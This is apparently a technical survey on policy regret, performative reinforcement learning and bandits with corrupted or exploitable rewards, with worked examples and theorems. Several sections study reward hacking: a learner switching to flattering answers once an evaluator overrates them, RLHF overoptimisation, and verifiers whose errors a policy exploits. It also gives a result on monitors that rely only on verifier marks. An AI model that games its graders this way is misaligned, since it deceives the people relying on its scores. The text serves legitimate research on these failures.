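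A player that always chose action 1 would do far better. The environment would run the same calculations on that player's history, in which the estimated loss of action 1 grows by 1 per round and that of action 2 stays at zero. On this history, EXP3's probability of choosing action 1 would soon fall towards zero, and the player's loss would fall with it. With EXP3's usual step size of √(2 ln K/(KT)), the player's total loss is about 830. EXP3's policy regret is therefore at least 499,000, although its ordinary regret is at most about 1,665.

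### Choosing the comparison

The EXP3 example is a simple model of an option that worsens as the learner comes to favour it, but the loss depends on what EXP3 would prefer, so a player that commits to one action avoids it. Suppose the loss were instead the share of recent rounds in which the learner played that action. Committing to one action would then give a loss of about 1 per round, and alternating between two actions about 1/2. The alternating learner would have negative policy regret against both actions, but this would not show whether some other mixture was better, so when an option worsens with use, the comparison has to include policies that mix actions.

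The choice of comparison also affects which behaviour counts as success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that pays each player 0.6 per round for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, they earn 0.6 throughout. Their ordinary regret is still linear, because it compares each player's earnings with those from defecting in every round while the other kept cooperating. If both keep their ordinary regret low, they end up defecting and earn 0.2. A learner cannot always keep both policy regret and ordinary regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018)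 gives loss sequences on which low policy regret forces linear ordinary regret, and others on which the reverse holds.

### Limited memory and mini-batches

Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result by limiting the environment's memory. An environment has memory m if its rewards depend only on the current action and the m before it. For example, a penalty for switching actions requires m = 1.

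The learner groups the rounds into mini-batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks an action at the start of each batch, the learner plays it for the whole batch, and the algorithm then receives the average reward as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the rewards no longer depend on any other action, so they are the same as if the learner had always played this one. In the earlier example, a batch of 50 rounds of action 2 earns at most 1, while a batch of action 1 earns at least 49, so the batch averages reveal a difference that single-round rewards hide.

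If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, each of which counts for τ rounds. The second allows for a loss of up to 1 in each of the first m rounds of every batch, when the loss can still depend on the previous batch's action. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. For EXP3, R(J) is of order √J, so the first term is of order √(τT). Longer batches increase this term and reduce the second. The two are of the same order when τ is about T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

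Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, which average 0.01 and 0.001 per round. A learner with regret of T^(2/3) needs a billion rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.001. With constants included, Arora and colleagues' bound for a million rounds, two actions and m = 1 is about 43,000, using batches of 47 rounds. The learner doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can ignore the first m rounds of each batch and choose the batch length τ accordingly, which reduces the growth to about m^(1/3).

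The rate T^(2/3) is essentially the best possible. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the main idea, using two actions and a setting where each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss. The losses of both actions follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action cannot tell whether it is the better one, so it learns something only when it switches. With a million rounds, the difference is 0.01 per round, and the learner needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches to detect it, which adds 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it loses 0.01 in a large share of the rounds, which also adds up to a loss on the order of 10,000.

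This random walk can leave any fixed range. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, replaced it with one whose value in each round is the sum of only about log T random steps, which keeps it within bounds. They also proved that an adversary can force any algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T to switch about T times, up to logarithmic factors. With a cost of 1 per switch, EXP3 without batches therefore has almost linear policy regret.

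*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the exact regret rate with switching costs is T^(2/3)/(log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions, so simple batches have slightly higher regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to observations close to a switch, where the two actions are easiest to compare. For two actions and a million rounds, the improvement is a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constant factors.

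| What the reward depends on | Best policy regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | √T | 1,000 |
| Current action and the last m | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| All actions so far | T | 1,000,000 |

The table omits constants and logarithms and covers rewards that can vary arbitrarily over time. The middle row depends on that arbitrary variation. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if losses are instead independent draws from fixed distributions, a learner facing switching costs can have regret of almost √T, because it needs only about log log T switches.

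### Opponents that respond to policies

In a Markov game, a second player's actions also affect the rewards and the next state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies an opponent that chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policies up to and including the current one. An opponent with unlimited memory can again force linear policy regret. Even with limited memory, an opponent can make learning take exponentially many episodes by changing how it responds over time.

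Even an opponent that always responds to a given policy in the same way can be too hard to learn about if its responses to different policies may be unrelated. Trying one policy then reveals little about how the opponent will respond to another, and with 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2^200 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent's responses are fixed and that it responds similarly to similar policies. Their algorithms then have policy regret of order √T. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of T^(2/3), which relies on losses that drift over time.

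*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that see only part of the state. The learner keeps one policy throughout each epoch. The maximum epoch length doubles each time, but the learner ends an epoch early if the data contradict its model. Because the learner rarely changes policy, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order mH·log T to the regret, where H is the number of steps per episode. The method also works if the opponent never completely forgets old policies, as long as their influence fades geometrically.

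Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues consider a fixed memory limit of m rounds too restrictive for repeated games. Even if an opponent looks back only one round, its reply affects the learner's next move, which affects the opponent's next reply, so one early move can influence play long after m rounds.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that change in response to the deployed policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) give each policy π its own MDP, M(π), with its own rewards and transition probabilities. A policy π is performatively optimal if its value in M(π) is at least as high as the value of any other policy π′ in M(π′). It is performatively stable if no other policy would have a higher value than π in M(π).

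Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions. If the learner plays action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive constant below 1/4. The average reward is

1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

The average reward is highest at θ = 1/4. For ε = 0.2, action a then gives a reward of 0.45 and b gives 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But this policy is not stable, because in the environment it creates, the learner would do better to play b every time. If it does, θ falls to zero and both actions give 0.5. This new policy is stable and has zero ordinary regret. But it gets 0.025 less reward per round than θ = 1/4 would get in the environment that θ = 1/4 would have created, or 25,000 less over a million rounds.

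One way to look for a stable policy is to retrain repeatedly, each time deploying the best policy for the environment that the previous one created. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges if the environment changes only gradually with the policy and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty on uneven visits to states and actions. For example, with one state, γ = 0.9 and rewards that change at a rate of 0.01, the penalty's coefficient must exceed 2,400, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. The penalty then matters far more than the reward, so we can conclude little from the theorem about retraining with a mild penalty.

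Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their learner deploys slightly different policies and measures how the value changes after the environment responds, so it takes its own influence into account. They prove that it converges in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a penalty again outweighs the environment's sensitivity. The resulting policy is optimal for the objective that includes this penalty.

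*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment changes gradually with the policy, and lets the learner draw its policy at random from a mixture in each episode. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture creates. Such a mixture may not exist if transition probabilities react to the policy. If the reaction changes them by at most ε_P, the learner can get close to global stability, but a shortfall of order γε_P/(1 − γ) may remain however long it trains. This shortfall disappears when only the rewards react, even if they change abruptly from one policy to the next.

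These results assume uncorrupted data about the environment that the policy has created. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) drops this assumption. After each deployment, an adversary may replace a share ε of the recorded rewards and next states with arbitrary values. Before updating the policy, the learner discards the values furthest from the median and averages the rest. Repeated retraining then ends close to a stable policy. The remaining distance has one part proportional to √ε and another that does not depend on ε, so reducing the share of false data from 4 to 1 percent halves the first part. The paper leaves open whether √ε is the best possible rate.

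The experiments used an 8-by-8 grid in which a cell's reward falls as the policy visits it more often. As the false rewards grew, retraining with plain averages fluctuated more, while the robust version hardly changed. A larger share of false data harmed both. The penalty in these experiments was 0.001, far below what the theorem requires, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers. The method converges to a stable policy, but that policy may not be a good one, and most of the data for each state and action must be uncorrupted.

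### When reward hacking calls for policy regret

In CoastRunners, ordinary regret on true reward measures the loss correctly, so policy regret is unnecessary. Finishing the race was worth the same no matter how often the boat had circled in the lagoon.

Lasting influence on an evaluator is different if it changes what is good for that person or what the learner can achieve later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a family of reward functions, where the learner's actions can affect which one the person currently holds. The same event may then be good under one function and bad under another. Policy regret specifies which history to compare with, but someone still has to decide which reward function should count. If the influence is permanent, the case resembles the example where the first action decides everything and no learner can guarantee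 low policy regret.

Policy regret must also be measured on true reward. Suppose honest answers have a true value of 0.7 and flattering answers 0.4. An evaluator rates honest answers at 0.7 and flattering answers at 0.6, but raises the rating for flattery to 0.9 after 20 flattering answers in a row. A learner that tries flattery a few rounds at a time observes only the 0.6 rating and chooses honest answers. A learner with batches of 100 rounds observes an average of 0.84 for flattery and switches to it, which loses 0.3 of true reward per round. This second learner has lower policy regret on observed reward because its batches are long enough to trigger the higher rating.

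A grader retrained on the policy's outputs also reacts to the learner. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the grader and trained the policy against it. A much larger fixed model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Ordinary regret would therefore be sound if measured on the fixed model's scores, but not on the retrained grader's scores, because a different policy would have led to a different grader.

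The graders became more accurate from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant. A grader trained only on the latest outputs has a memory of one round, as the mini-batching theorem requires. A grader trained on all the data so far depends on every earlier policy, so the theorem does not cover it, but pooling all the data gave much higher true reward in these experiments.

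## Exploitable actions: when the learner's choices set the amount of corruption

A grader that stays fixed during training makes the same average error every time it scores a given action. Write ε(a) for this error, so that action a has an observed mean of μ(a) + ε(a). Over T rounds, the total corruption is

C = |ε(a_1)| + |ε(a_2)| + … + |ε(a_T)|.

The learner's actions, not an adversary, determine how large C becomes. A learner that seeks high observed reward tends to play actions whose errors are large and positive.

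### A true bound that guarantees nothing

In the three-action example, action 3 has an observed mean of 0.95 and a true mean of 0.1. A learner that settles on it for 1,000,000 rounds accumulates a total corruption of about 850,000 and a regret of about 600,000. The bound √(KT) + KC is then about 2.55 million, and even √T + C is about 851,000. Both bounds are correct, but they exceed 600,000, the largest regret any learner could have in this example. More rounds don't close the gap, because each further play of action 3 adds 0.85 to C and only 0.6 to the regret.

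Choosing a budget in advance is no easier. The elimination algorithm SE-WR, given an assumed budget of B, allows for corruption to shift each action's average reward by B/N after N plays. Action 3 appears to lead action 1 by 0.25, so SE-WR cannot drop action 1 until 2B/N falls below 0.25, which takes at least 8B plays of each. By then action 3 alone has contributed 0.85 × 8B = 6.8B of corruption, so the total exceeds the assumed budget well before SE-WR wrongly drops action 1.

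Only a budget of 850,000 is safe whatever the learner does. With that budget, SE-WR never drops an action, so it plays each one a third of the time and loses about 267,000. This is less than a trusting learner loses but no better than picking actions at random.

### Overstated and understated actions

The attacks described earlier, which succeed with corruption of order log T, understate the rewards of good actions. In one simulation by Jun and colleagues, an ε-greedy learner played the worse of two actions in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack.

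Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study what happens when nobody can understate the best action. They have in mind a recommender system whose restaurants offer discounts to earn better reviews. Each restaurant has a budget B for changing its own reward and cannot touch anyone else's. They prove that ordinary UCB, which makes no allowance for corruption, plays a restaurant with gap Δ at most

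max(3B/Δ, 81σ²·ln T/Δ²) + 3

times on average, where σ measures the noise. After 3B/Δ plays, the false rewards can have raised the restaurant's average by at most Δ/3. After 81σ²·ln T/Δ² plays, the bonus that UCB adds for uncertainty is also at most Δ/3. The remaining third of the gap is enough to cover sampling error, so the restaurant rarely looks best after that. It costs the learner about 3B in regret, or the usual amount of order ln T/Δ if that is larger. Feng and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, and none of the three algorithms needs to know the budgets.

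The difference comes from which data the learner collects next. It keeps playing an action it overestimates, so uncorrupted rewards can bring the average down, but it stops playing one it underestimates, so that error can last. An overestimate is corrected only if uncorrupted rewards eventually arrive, and for action 3 they never do. In the restaurant model, an error like that would take a corruption budget of 0.85 per round, and the bound on the number of plays would exceed T.

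A fixed grader can also understate a good action. Suppose a grading program cannot parse the format of the best kind of answer and gives it a reward of 0 instead of 0.7. The other kind has a true and observed mean of 0.5. For a learner that receives only the program's marks, this is an ordinary bandit problem with a gap of 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1 (so σ is at most 1/2), the bound for B = 0 limits UCB to about 1,122 plays of the better answer in a million rounds. The table uses the same bound to compare this case with a choice between actions 1 and 3 of the earlier example.

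| Fixed error | True means | Observed means | Total corruption | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action overstated | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.95 | at least 846,000 | at least 597,000 |
| Good action understated | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | at most 785 | at least 199,700 |

The learner loses about 0.7 of true reward per unit of corruption in the first case and more than 250 in the second. For a fixed grader, then, total corruption is a poor predictor of the damage. The size of the error at each action relative to that action's gap matters more.

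### Errors in proportion to the gap

The usual way to describe an imperfect reward model is to say that it is off by at most some constant e at every action. In a linear bandit this gives a regret bound of order d√T + e√d·T, and a loss of order eT is unavoidable in the worst case. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, argue that a model does not have to be accurate everywhere to be useful for choosing actions. It has to distinguish good actions from bad ones, so larger errors are tolerable at worse actions. They therefore assume what is here called gap-dependent error:

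|ε(a)| ≤ ρ·Δ(a) for every action a.

If ρ is 0.5, an action that is 0.2 worse than the best may have an error of up to 0.1. The best action has a gap of zero, so its value must be exactly right, which rules out the marking program above.

Under this condition, corruption limits itself. Let R be the learner's regret, which is the sum of the gaps of the actions it played. Adding up the condition over all rounds gives C ≤ ρR. Suppose the learner also has a corruption-robust guarantee of the form R ≤ √T + κC, where κ is the cost of each unit of corruption. Together these give

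R ≤ √T + κρR,

and if κρ is below 1, rearranging gives

R ≤ √T/(1 − κρ).

The regret bound no longer depends on the total corruption. False rewards accumulate only while the learner plays inferior actions, and a robust learner facing little corruption soon plays them less often. Over a million rounds, the bound is 2,000 for κρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for κρ = 0.9. It gives no limit once κρ reaches 1.

The derivation leaves out a practical difficulty. The guarantee holds only if the learner starts with a budget at least as large as C, but C depends on the regret, which depends on the budget. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues resolve this by choosing a budget β that is consistent with the regret it leads to. In a simplified version where no error exceeds 1, the budget satisfies

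β = ρ(√T + κβ) + 1, so β = (ρ√T + 1)/(1 − κρ).

Suppose the corruption exceeded the budget β, and consider the first round in which it did. Before that round, the budget was large enough, so the guarantee held and regret was at most √T + κβ. The corruption was at most ρ times that, which is β − 1. One more round adds at most 1, so the total is at most β, which contradicts the assumption that it exceeded β. The corruption therefore never exceeds the budget. With κ = 10, ρ = 0.05 and a million rounds, β is 102 and the regret is at most 2,020.

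This argument needs a guarantee that holds after every round, not only at the end. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtain one by restarting the algorithm with a horizon that doubles each time. Their full theorem includes terms for chance variation and requires ρ to be no larger than either 1/2 or 1/(4κ). The learner doesn't need to know the actual value of ρ, because it can compute its budget from the largest value the theorem allows.

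If κρ is greater than 1, no budget β is consistent. Raising β by one unit allows κ more units of regret, which can cause κρ more units of corruption, more than the one unit added to the budget.

### How small ρ must be in linear problems

A robust linear bandit algorithm has a corruption term of about dC·log T, so κ is about d·log T and the reduction works for ρ of order 1/(d·log T). Liu, Yin and Wang had already proved a similar result for LinUCB without modifying it for corruption. Its regret is of order d√T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithms, if ρ is below a threshold of order 1/(d√log T). With ten dimensions, a trillion rounds, and actions, weights and noise of unit scale, their condition requires ρ to be below about 0.0025, so an error may be at most a quarter of one percent of the action's gap. They conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of error in most practical cases because 1/√log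 T is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but that figure leaves out the condition's division by 8d.

An elimination algorithm can do better because it removes the worst actions, which have the largest errors. In each phase, the learner plays an optimal design over the remaining actions. If the errors on these actions are at most e, they shift each estimate by at most about 2√d·e. Under gap-dependent error, e is at most ρ times the largest remaining gap g. For ρ = 1/(64√d), the shift is at most g/32, which is small enough for the best action to survive and the bound on the remaining gaps to halve. The bound on the errors then halves too, so the same argument applies in the next phase.

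Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove in this way that a ρ of order 1/√d is enough for regret of order d√T. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same order in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, with the condition ρ ≤ 1/(16√d), which is about 0.02 for ten dimensions. Their algorithm changes its plan only about log T times, and its regret is of order log T/Δ when every inferior action has a gap of at least Δ.

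Liu, Yin and Wang had conjectured that some algorithm could achieve regret of √T/(1 − ρ) for every ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues disproved this with a problem in which small errors hide the best action among very many others. The problem has 10,001 dimensions and three million actions, represented by vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, so that the product of any two is at most about 0.11. The unknown weight vector equals the vector of the best action, so the linear model gives that action a reward of 1 and every other action at most 0.11. These small values would normally help the learner find the best action, but errors of at most 0.11 bring them all to exactly zero. Each of the other actions has a gap of 1, so ρ is only 0.11, yet the learner sees only noise around zero until it plays the best action. In a million rounds it can try at most a third of the actions.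 If the best action is picked at random, the learner misses it with probability at least 2/3 and loses 1 in every round.

In general, regret is linear in T on some problem once ρ reaches √(8·log(3T)/(d − 1)). This threshold matches the order 1/√d up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants leave a wide range of ρ undecided. In 10,001 dimensions, elimination is proven to work up to ρ = 0.0006 and to fail from about 0.11. In ten dimensions, the failure threshold exceeds 1, so it rules out no value of ρ that the definition allows.

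| Problem | Method | ρ at most of order | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit | LinUCB | 1/(d√log T) | d√T/(1 − ρ) |
| Linear bandit | Reduction to corruption | 1/(d·log T) | d√T |
| Linear bandit | Specialised elimination | 1/√d | d√T |
| Linear MDP | Reduction to corruption | 1/(dH) | √(d³H²T) |

In the MDP result, transitions are only approximately linear in the d features. For each policy, the total approximation error over an episode must average at most ρ times the policy's shortfall from the best policy. Transitions in states that only bad policies visit can therefore be far from linear. The threshold 1/(dH) for ρ comes from the corruption term HdC in an earlier robust algorithm. With ten features and ten steps, it is about 0.01, before constants and logarithms.

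A small ρ is sufficient for linear learners but not always necessary. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 20 and 18. The learner assumes that these rewards are 3θ and θ for some unknown θ. Any least-squares estimate of θ lies between 20/3 and 18, depending on how often the learner has played each action, and every value in this range gives the first action the higher predicted reward. The learner therefore chooses correctly, even though its model is off by at least 8.5 for one of the actions and their mean rewards differ by only 2. Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order √T for ε-greedy and LinUCB whenever the fitted model ranks the best action first for every mix of actions in the data.

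### When the judged reward is hidden

In all these results on gap-dependent error, the learner observes the reward that defines its regret, plus noise, and only its model of that reward is wrong. In reward hacking, the learner observes the grader's score, but its regret is defined by a true reward that it never sees. If we applied the theorems to the scores in the three-action example, action 3 would count as the best action and regret would be measured against it.

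Part of the idea still applies. The following derivation needs only the definition from the papers above, though the derivation itself is not from them. ε(a) is now the grader's error, and Δ(a) is the gap in true reward.

Suppose |ε(a)| ≤ ρ·Δ(a) for every action and ρ is below 1. The best action has no error, so its observed mean is μ*. Any other action has an observed mean of at most

μ(a) + ρ·Δ(a) = μ* − (1 − ρ)·Δ(a),

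which is below μ*. The best action therefore stays on top, and every observed gap is at least 1 − ρ times the true gap. Adding up over the rounds gives

true regret ≤ observed regret/(1 − ρ).

An ordinary bandit algorithm is then enough for a finite set of separate actions, and it needs neither a corruption budget nor the value of ρ. If ρ exceeds 1, an action's error can be larger than its gap, so an action with an overstated reward can appear better than the best one.

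| Action | Gap | Error | Error divided by gap | Observed lead of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no restriction | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.42 | −0.25 |

With only the first two actions, the grader has ρ = 0.5. Over a million rounds, EXP3 has an expected observed regret of at most about 1,665, so its true regret is at most about 3,330. Adding action 3 raises ρ to 1.42, and the guarantee no longer holds. The self-limiting argument is stricter than necessary here. With three separate actions, κ is about 3, so the argument requires ρ to be below 1/3 and already fails for action 2.

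The linear results also apply if the true reward is linear in the features, with ρ/(1 − ρ) in place of ρ, because the errors are then at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the observed gaps. But one has to establish that ρ is small without relying on the learner's data, because when ρ can exceed 1, those data may fit more than one answer about which action is truly best.

The condition is also stricter than the ranking requires. What matters is how much the grader overstates an action relative to the best one, so the best action stays on top whenever

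ε(a) − ε(a*) < Δ(a) for every inferior action a,

where a* is the best action. A grader may understate inferior actions by any amount. It may also add the same bonus to everything. A bonus of 0.2 on every output would produce a total corruption of 200,000 over a million rounds without changing any decision. Liu, Yin and Wang allow for such a constant shift in a weaker version of their definition.

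A ρ above 1 does not always mean serious harm either. Suppose a fourth action has a true mean of 0.69 and an observed mean of 0.72. Its gap is 0.01 and its error is 0.03, so ρ is 3. If a learner with actions 1, 2 and 4 settles on action 4, it loses only 0.01 per round. A limit proportional to the gap is strictest for near-optimal actions, where choosing the wrong one loses the least reward. A plain limit on the error is more informative for those actions, because if no score is off by more than e, the action with the highest score is at most 2e worse than the best. A useful description of a real grader might allow a small fixed error for near-optimal actions and an error proportional to the gap for the others.

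### Fixed errors in policy-gradient training

Errors in the rewards for a few transitions can be enough to make a bad policy score highest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes experiments with proxy rewards that have such errors. The researchers picked a policy from the worst quarter by true reward and added the same bonus to each of the three transitions it used most, leaving all other rewards correct. In three problems built this way, the policies with the highest proxy reward ranked at only the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true reward.

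In language-model training, the grader is often a verifier, a program that passes or fails each output. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several outputs for the same prompt, with a verifier that makes mistakes. Let p be the probability of a bad output and let J be the share of good outputs that pass minus the share of bad outputs that pass. Then p changes at a rate proportional to

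−J·p²(1 − p)²/σ(p),

where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards at that value of p and is always positive. The sign of J therefore decides the outcome: if J is positive, bad outputs die out, and if it is negative, they take over. This is the ranking condition for two outcomes. With true rewards of 1 and 0 the gap is 1, and the verifier overstates a bad output relative to a good one by 1 − J, which is less than the gap exactly when J is positive. The verifier's error rates otherwise affect only the speed of learning.

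This analysis assumes that all bad outputs are equally likely to pass, which is false when some are exploitable. Suppose a verifier passes 90 percent of good outputs and, at the start of training, 5 percent of bad ones. J is then 0.85, which predicts success. But suppose the 5 percent consists entirely of one kind of bad output that always passes. Its mean observed reward is 1, against 0.9 for good outputs, so a policy that maximises observed reward ends up producing it. As it does so, the share of bad outputs that pass rises from 5 percent towards 100. An error rate measured before training describes the starting policy's outputs, and training changes which outputs the policy produces.

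Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine how individual errors affect policy-gradient training. In their simplest case, each output has a score that determines its probability, and the score changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's current average reward).

An output whose reward is below the starting average therefore generally becomes less likely, and how far below makes little difference. Errors in the rewards of such outputs are mostly harmless unless one of those outputs is the best one. If the policy in the three-action example starts with equal probabilities, its average observed reward is 0.75. Actions 1 and 2 are both below this, so the policy moves away from the best action from the start.

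Understating the reward of some outputs even helps training. A policy can come to put most of its probability on a mediocre output if that output is much more common at the start than the best one, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre output lower than it deserves keeps the policy away from it. The usual test of a reward model, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, counts this error as heavily as an overstated bad output. Shang and colleagues devised variants that weight each ranking error by its likely harm. These typically predicted a language model's performance after training better than the usual test did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

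They also prove that errors on outputs with a low starting probability have little effect, but only for a limited training time (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). The highest starting probability the theorem covers shrinks exponentially with training time. For an error of 0.85, feature vectors of length 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point in the final probabilities, this limit is about one in a million for a training time of 1 and one in 20 billion for a training time of 2.

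A calculation with only actions 1 and 3 shows that the theorem is conservative. If p is the probability of action 3, then under the rule above p grows at the rate 0.5·p²(1 − p)². Starting from 10 percent, action 3 takes a training time of about 27 to reach a probability of one half. Starting from 0.1 percent, it takes about 2,030, and for most of that longer period the policy earns nearly the full true reward of 0.7 and the total corruption grows slowly. With exact gradients and no limit on training, a low starting probability delays the exploitable action from becoming the most likely one but does not prevent it.

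## When no data can separate false reward from true

A learner cannot tell from its own rewards whether a condition such as gap-dependent error holds. Everitt and colleagues proved that without some assumption linking observed reward to true reward, no amount of data lets a learner distinguish false reward from true.

### A world and its mirror image

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, has finitely many states, and each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function f turns this into f(s, r(s)), the only reward the learner observes. The function never changes, so a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit. The learner knows which worlds (combinations of true rewards and corruption function) are possible, but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across the possible worlds.

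Suppose every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any world then has a mirror image, in which 1 − r(s) replaces the true reward r(s) and f(s, 1 − x) replaces f(s, x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

f(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = f(s, r(s)),

the same as before. The transitions are also the same, so the learner has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.

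Let G be the learner's expected true reward over T steps in the first world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could earn there. In the mirror world, the learner earns T − G and the best policy earns T − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the first world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret any policy could have, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum.

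The three-action example also has a mirror image.

| Action | Observed mean | True mean | True mean in the mirror | Loss per round | Loss per round in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the mirror world, action 3 really is the best. A learner that avoids it because its reward looks suspiciously high loses as much there as one that trusts the reward loses in the first world. Each action's losses in the two worlds add up to 0.6, so no learner can guarantee a loss below 0.3 per round in both.

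Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar result for language models trained on a verifier's pass marks. Their verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. The training record includes every prompt, response and mark, and the model's parameters and gradients. Training uses only the marks, so the record has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer wrong accepted responses without also reducing the correct ones, because swapping which accepted responses are correct and which are wrong would leave the record unchanged.

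This applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the verifier's marks. A person who understands the task may well recognise a wrong response, but only by using knowledge that these monitors lack.

### Two corrupt states are enough

The first theorem allows every state to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also consider a much easier problem, in which at most q states are corrupt and the learner can reach any state and stay there. This problem also assumes that, for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

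One learner maximises expected observed reward. A second, Bayesian learner maximises expected true reward. It starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities on what it observes. Because it uses observed reward only as evidence, it avoids a state that it believes to be corrupt.

With n states, both learners can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, even if only two states are corrupt. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the learner has nothing more to learn and settles on one, say the state with an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, that state has a true reward of 0.1, the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight observed rewards are correct. The learner cannot distinguish this world from an uncorrupted one, so it stays where it is and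 loses 0.9 at every step. With 1,000 states, only two of them corrupt, it can lose 0.999 per step.

The same construction works whenever the Bayesian learner comes to prefer one state to all the others, whichever state that is. Almost any set of initial probabilities leads to such a preference.

This result concerns the worst case. The Bayesian learner does as well as any learner can on average across the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its initial probabilities. But data cannot correct those probabilities where two worlds produce the same observations, so the designer still has to specify how observed reward relates to true reward. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among many high-reward states, reduces the worst-case loss when few states are corrupt.

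### What a corruption budget assumes

The positive results for bandits also depend on such a link. The regret bound of Gupta and colleagues is of order K·C∞ plus the usual logarithmic term. It holds for any total corruption, but it is informative only if C∞ grows more slowly than T. The average corruption of every action, at most C∞/T per round, then shrinks to zero, so the long-run averages of the observed rewards are correct and no state can be permanently corrupt.

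A corruption budget allows two mirror worlds only if the best and worst actions differ little in total true reward. Suppose that an action has a true mean of μ(a) in one world and 1 − μ(a) in the mirror world, and that the total corruption is at most C∞ in each. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the corruption of this action differs between them by |1 − 2μ(a)| per round. Hence T·|1 − 2μ(a)| is at most 2C∞, and every mean lies within C∞/T of 1/2. The best and worst actions then differ by at most 2C∞ over all T rounds, and the mirror argument can force a regret of at most C∞, which agrees with the bandit lower bound of order C∞.

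Another natural assumption is that the observed reward in every state is within some small ε of the true reward. Everitt and colleagues reject it because all their examples violate it. In one, shower water makes a household robot's reward sensor fail, and the robot receives the maximum reward for as long as it stays in the shower. A limit on the number of corrupt states, rather than on the size of the errors, fits this example, but the ten-state case shows that it is not enough on its own.

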